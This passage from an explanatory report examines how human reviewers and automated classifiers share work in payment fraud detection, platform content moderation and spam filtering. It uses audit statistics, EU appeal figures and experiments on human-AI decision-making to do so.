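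The researchers tested the new method on synthetic bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one setting, a miss cost about 17 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss counts as 1, the cost per 100 flagged applications in that setting was 4.6 for the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with the new method. These figures are weak evidence on whether people are worth employing, because the researchers designed each simulated analyst to do better on average than refusing every flagged application.

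The gain from matching cases to people is also uncertain. An earlier study, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), simulated 50 analysts of several types. Sending them doubtful cases at random reduced the total penalty for errors from 918 to about 755, while assigning cases by predicted skill reduced it only to about 780. Assigning by predicted skill worked better for some teams of simpler simulated analysts. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to show who was good at catching them, and a real team would have the same difficulty. They stress that simulated analysts can't replace data from real ones.

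Assigning cases by skill can also make good analysts look bad, because they get the hardest ones. The 2024 paper suggests giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those.

A team can also have enough analysts but at the wrong hours. Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, lets a bank hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which it goes through unless someone has refused it. In 2025 the official scheme for recovering money after a transfer returned only 9% of the value in claims it had accepted. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, simulated a review team working under these rules. When staffing didn't follow the daily pattern of transfers, 52% of alerts expired before anyone dealt with them. Rescheduling the same staff hours to match that pattern reduced this to 2%. The simulation uses an assumed level of analyst accuracy,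 so it supports the point about timing but can't show how much fraud analysts would stop.

For very small payments, even prompt and accurate review isn't worth its cost. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) examines payments made by AI agents, whose median value is $0.007. At an assumed $1 per review, checking a median payment costs about 143 times its value. The paper proposes that a person review the agent, rather than each payment, once enough evidence of suspicious activity has built up.

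### What refused payments never reveal

A retailer usually learns that it accepted a fraudulent payment when the cardholder disputes the charge. A refused payment can't be disputed, so the selective labels problem arises here too. A classifier trained to treat every refused payment as fraud will learn the mistakes of the analysts and earlier classifiers.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes using random audits to decide which ranges of scores a classifier may handle alone. The organisation first sets error limits. For example, no more than 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent, and no more than 5% of automatically refused ones may be honest. It then investigates a random sample of payments at every score, including those it would otherwise have decided automatically. It automates a range only if a cautious upper estimate of the error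 rate is within the limit, and people review payments in all other ranges.

Strict error limits require many audits. Even if the audits find no errors, an organisation needs 149 to be 95% confident that the error rate in a single range is below 2%, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Deng's method requires more because it tests many ranges over many days and allows for the greater chance of a lucky result.

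Deng tested the procedure on public data about online payments. By one day in the test, 6,643 past audits in the lowest range of scores had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.9%, just under the 2% limit, so the system automatically approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. People reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, a total of 798 reviews. Of the automatic approvals, 41 (1.5%) were fraudulent.

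The audits take up some of the time that automation saves. When Deng audited 5% of payments in this dataset, people had to review 27% of all payments, because the evidence supported less automation. Auditing 10% reduced the share they reviewed to 23%, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%, as audits became most of the work.

Old evidence is another problem. The audits in the example were 15 days old on average, and fraudsters may have changed their methods since. Deng proves that no amount of past data can guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change. The example assumes no change. If the fraud rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day, the share of payments that the method could automate over the whole test would drop from 84% to 53%. At 0.05 points a day, that share would be about 5%.

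Automatic refusal was harder to justify, and the audits in Deng's two payment datasets never provided enough evidence for it. A real retailer would also find refused payments harder to audit, because it would have to contact the customer or let a few suspicious payments through and accept the losses.

Deng simulated the audits using datasets with known answers, but real auditors make mistakes. The analysts in the 2022 experiment caught only about half of the frauds in the review band. If auditors in the example had missed half, the method would still have approved the range, even though the true fraud rate would have been about 2.6%, above the limit. Audits therefore need a more reliable check than an ordinary review, such as asking the cardholder to confirm the charge or waiting to see whether anyone disputes it.

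The limits are also based on the number of payments rather than their value. Among the payments approved automatically in Deng's other payment dataset, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments. A retailer that wants to control losses would need to set a separate limit on value, which Deng's guarantee doesn't cover, or send large payments to human reviewers regardless of their score.

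## Content moderation and spam

When a platform wrongly removes a post or leaves one up, no later event reveals the mistake the way a disputed charge can reveal missed fraud. Whether the post broke the rules depends on how someone interprets them, so platforms usually check a decision by asking another reviewer.

### How a platform divides the work

According to Social Media Today's *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. People were involved in removing the other six million or so. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

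On a platform that uses both classifiers and moderators, the classifiers decide the clear cases and send the rest to the moderators' queue, which software can sort by urgency. Users report posts that the classifiers allowed. An author whose post is removed can complain to the platform and, in the EU, then take the dispute to an independent body.

Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook*, gives two main reasons for automating so much content moderation. There is too much content for people to review, and viewing violent and degrading material harms reviewers. People stay involved because classifiers misjudge context and become less accurate when posts differ from their training data.

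It is hard to tell how much of the moderation is done by people. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' periodic reports to the EU with their entries in its public register for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but marked none of their decisions in the register as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, although it had acted on most posts the day they appeared. If the platforms still report this way, the register's September 2026 figure of 43% for fully automated decisions is too low.

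### What reversals on appeal measure

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. People have more reason to appeal a decision that looks mistaken, so this figure doesn't measure the error rate across all decisions.

Suppose users appeal a share a of decisions, the platform reverses a share r of those, and a share e of the decisions that nobody appealed are wrong. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, the overall error rate is

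ar + (1 − a)e.

The reversal rate is only r, and appeals provide no information about e. The table applies this to two platforms in the second half of 2025, using complaint figures from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* and the platforms' own counts of their actions, which Trujillo and colleagues collected.

| | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation actions | 259 million | 78 million |
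| Complaints | 15.4 million | 7.0 million |
| Share of complaints reversed | 46.2% | 9.6% |
| Reversals as a share of actions | 2.8% | 0.9% |

TikTok users appealed about 6% of the platform's moderation actions. Its overall error rate would be 3.7% if 1% of the unappealed actions were wrong, and 7.5% if 5% were wrong.

YouTube's lower reversal rate doesn't show that it was more accurate. It issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, so many of the complaints it received may have been hopeless. Its staff may also be slower to admit a mistake.

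Social Media Today reports that TikTok says reviewers confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions in the same half-year as correct. This is barely compatible with losing nearly half of all appeals, even though few decisions are appealed. Reversals alone amount to 2.8% of actions, while TikTok's figure implies an error rate of only 2.4%. TikTok's figure may still be right, because the two figures cover different sets of decisions: users can also appeal decisions made by people. But it leaves little room for mistakes that nobody appealed. The register contains only 169 million of these actions, and the reversals equal 4.2% of that number.

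Platforms lose far more often when outside bodies decide disputes. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes these bodies settled in that half-year. Many of these losses are probably procedural. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions by one such body. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. When the centre could see the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

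That 59% combines 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a post up. Appeals can therefore expose misses as well as false alarms, if somebody saw the post and objected. But the cases include only decisions that users cared enough to challenge, and some users may never have found out how to appeal. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's provisional view that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't meet the law's requirements.

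### The platforms' own accuracy scores

EU law also requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated systems. The first three columns below come from Trujillo and colleagues, and the last is calculated from those three.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the posts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
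| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

If π is the share of tested posts that break the rules, then

accuracy = 1 − π × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision].

So few Facebook posts break the rules that Facebook can miss nearly half of all violations and still round its accuracy up to 100%. If TikTok's three figures describe one set of posts, 96% of the posts in that set broke the rules. The set can't be all of TikTok's uploads, because TikTok removes only about 0.5% of those, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

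TikTok's "recall" seems to be the share of the violations it found that machines dealt with, because TikTok gives the same figure, 93.8%, for the share of violating content its systems acted on without human review. That definition leaves out violations that nobody found. YouTube's 0.15% may reflect some other unusual definition. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of posts, whatever share of those posts were violations. The scores therefore can't be used to rank the systems or to work out what human review adds, though this doesn't mean the systems are bad.

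### When the correct answer is a matter of policy

In May 2023 a Pakistani news outlet posted a video of a politician telling parliament that public officials, himself included, should be "hanged". Over three months, Meta's systems flagged the post 45 times as a possible violation of its rule against inciting violence. Two reviewers then looked at it and disagreed about whether it broke the rule. The account was in a programme that gives some users extra review, so the post went to Meta's policy and subject experts, who left it up. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, agreed with them.

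Both reviewers saw the same words. The answer depended on whether the politician was speaking figuratively, which the Board decided from the whole speech and from how Pakistani politicians usually talk. It also depended on an exception for posts that raise awareness, which at the time appeared only in Meta's internal guidelines. If the outlet had been an ordinary user, the outcome might have depended on which reviewer's decision stood.

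If each of the 45 flags had led to a fresh review with a 5% chance of wrongful removal, the post would have had only a 10% chance (0.95 to the power of 45) of staying up. A platform needs to keep track of its reviewers' earlier decisions, or a post that the classifier keeps flagging will eventually be wrongly removed.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. In a case about news coverage of a terrorist group, two of Meta's reviewers found that a post broke the rule against praising such groups. The Oversight Board found that an allowance for news reporting applied, and took the two decisions as a sign that reviewers didn't understand how the rule and the allowance interact.

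*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how users, an AI system and professional moderators judged the same ten comments from AOL's news pages. OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections, supplied the data. Two comments each involved violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The AI either published a comment and sent it for checking, or held it until a person approved it. A professional moderator made the final decision. Later, 863 registered users said whether they would leave each comment up.

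The AI published seven of the ten comments and the professionals published five. They disagreed on four comments, including both examples of hate speech. At those rates, they would have agreed on half the comments by chance, so agreeing on six is weak evidence that they applied the same standard.

Users chose to publish comments 66% of the time. Their decisions matched the AI's in 65% of cases and the professionals' in 54%, which Barnoy describes as closer alignment with the AI. But a program that published every comment would have matched users 66% of the time. The AI's higher match rate is probably due mostly to its leniency rather than to agreement with users about which comments were worst.

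Barnoy's figures for each comment imply that two users picked at random would have agreed 60% of the time on average. A program that gave the majority's answer on every comment would have matched individual users only 67% of the time, so the AI's 65% was close to the best possible score.

Much of the disagreement was about the threshold for removal. When users chose to publish, 38% of their reasons were that the comment wasn't toxic, and 35% were that it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. A better classifier can't settle the second kind of disagreement, because people can agree on how toxic a comment is and still disagree about whether to remove it.

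The study used ten comments, too few to give reliable rates for any category. The users were volunteers who saw each comment without the article or the thread. The professionals judged comments that the AI had already published or held, and those decisions may have influenced them.

### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Suppose a policy does give one correct answer for every post, and reviewers reach it 90% of the time. If a single reviewer's verdicts serve as the answer key, a perfect classifier will score 90%. A classifier that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the reviewer's, will score

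(0.95 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 86%.

A classifier that has learned to copy the reviewer's mistakes could score 100% when tested against the reviewer's decisions. Once scores approach the rate at which reviewers agree with the policy, a further rise may mean only that the classifier copies reviewers more closely.

Taking the majority verdict of three reviewers raises the accuracy of the key from 90% to 97% if they err independently. It helps much less when reviewers share a misunderstanding, as in the terrorism case. The remedy in that case is to rewrite the guidance and relabel the posts.

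A change in how reviewers label posts can also look like a change in the posts themselves. In late 2025, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. A platform that judged a new classifier by comparing the two periods would have wrongly blamed the classifier for the rise.

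### Experiments with people and models

The best-known experiments in this area predate current language models. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help, people were right about 51% of the time, roughly chance, while the model was right 87% of the time. Showing people explanations without the model's answer helped only slightly. People did better the more they deferred to the model. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy to about 62%, and also telling them that the model was highly accurate raised it to about 75%.

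*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh et al., 2022) tested about 15,000 people on real and manipulated videos. People and the leading detection model were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, and people who saw the model's prediction did better than either alone. However, wrong predictions often made them less accurate. The result depends on people and the model being about equally accurate, and both deepfakes and detectors have changed a great deal since the study.

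DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. These participants were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than those who saw no fact-checks.

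The 90% is a misleading measure of the help they received. Of the 20 true headlines, ChatGPT confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Belief in the four it wrongly called false fell by about 13 percentage points. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, nearly all of it by raising belief in the true ones, which ChatGPT helped with least. The experiment shows the harm of a checker that is good at identifying false headlines but not true ones, and is poor evidence about a checker that is good at identifying both.

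Newer models are better at both. The fact-checking experiments described earlier suggest that people still help when these models are unsure, but that they help less as models improve. Those experiments used questions with factual answers, so they may understate how much people help when the answer depends on policy.

Platforms are already using such models. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* mentions a pilot of large language models in moderation, and Meta began deploying more advanced AI enforcement systems in early 2026. Meta reports how much content it wrongly removes, but not how reviewers, the new systems and the two together compare on the same posts.

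### Choosing in advance where to trust the model

Human moderators can't keep up with a large platform by reviewing posts one at a time. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested an alternative in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. People wrote keyword rules to identify comments on which a model's decisions could be trusted, instead of judging each comment themselves. The model could then act alone on comments that matched a rule, so a single rule could cover thousands of comments.

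The model was trained on Wikipedia comments, and the researchers tested the method on both Wikipedia and Reddit, where the language differed from its training data. They found that letting the model act only where people's rules allowed could make its decisions more reliable than letting it act everywhere. However, the model then covers less of the content. As when reviewers check only flagged posts, recall can't rise, so violations outside the rules still need another way to reach a reviewer. Keyword rules also quickly become less effective once people learn which words to avoid.

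### Spam: people as suppliers of labels

Spam filtering is even more automated, and providers have hardly anyone review individual messages or accounts. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's US business blocked the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts in the second quarter of 2026, too many for any review team to consider one by one. People mainly contribute by labeling examples, usually by pressing a "report spam" or "not spam" button, and the provider retrains the filter on those labels.

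A single user report is weak evidence that a message is spam. Suppose a filter delivers a million messages, of which 1% are spam. Users report 10% of the spam, or 1,000 messages. They also report 0.2% of the legitimate messages, or 1,980, perhaps because they are tired of a newsletter or press the wrong button. About two-thirds of the reports are wrong, even though users are 50 times as likely to report a spam message as a legitimate one.

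A provider can't trust any one user's spam report, but reports are still useful as labels because spammers send the same message to many people. If a spam message and a newsletter each reach 10,000 inboxes, the spam will attract about 1,000 reports and the newsletter about 20. A provider that counts reports by sender or by message can easily tell them apart. Spammers can weaken this defence by varying the text, sending fewer copies from each account, or using accounts they control to mark their own messages as "not spam".

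Spammers can send test messages to their own inboxes until one gets past the filter. Retraining always lags behind new tactics, because the filter can't learn one until people have reported it. An analyst who recognises the tactic from the first few reports can block it sooner and label other examples for the next round of training.

Mistaken labels are hardest to correct once the filter has acted on them. If a filter learns to send a newsletter to the spam folder, few subscribers will see it there and press "not spam", so the next round of training data will contain little evidence of the error, which is another case of the selective labels problem. Random mistakes by reviewers partly cancel out in training, but a classifier can learn systematic ones. A moderation classifier trained on decisions like those in the terrorism case would learn to remove news reports, and would apply that rule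 to every post it checked.

### Where to spend reviewers' time

A platform with a few thousand moderators gets more from an hour spent reviewing a new scam than from an hour spent confirming obvious scams, because the review may lead to thousands of correct removals. Cases that depend on context also deserve time, but from reviewers who know the language and the politics and can see the surrounding conversation. Adding a second reviewer who has the same short text and the same unclear rule may not make the decision more accurate.

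Appeals bring in evidence that the classifier may not have had, because the author can explain what a post meant, but they are slow. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. A photographer who contested the removal of a nude in December 2025 got it back the following March, although the nipples had been blurred as Meta's rules require. Such a delay would be too long for a political speech shortly before an election, so platforms need capable reviewers to check time-sensitive posts before removal as well as after it.

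Random audits require fewer reviews to measure false alarms than to measure misses. If about 98% of automatic removals are correct, checking 2,000 of them would measure that rate to within 0.7 percentage points. But if one live post in 1,000 breaks a rule, reviewers have to read 100,000 posts to encounter about 100 violations, and people miss many violations when they are that rare.

Meta says it has begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model misses the same violations as the model that enforces the rules, the figures will leave them out and the platform will appear safer than it is. To detect this, people would have to label part of each sample, including posts that both models passed, without seeing the measuring model's answer.
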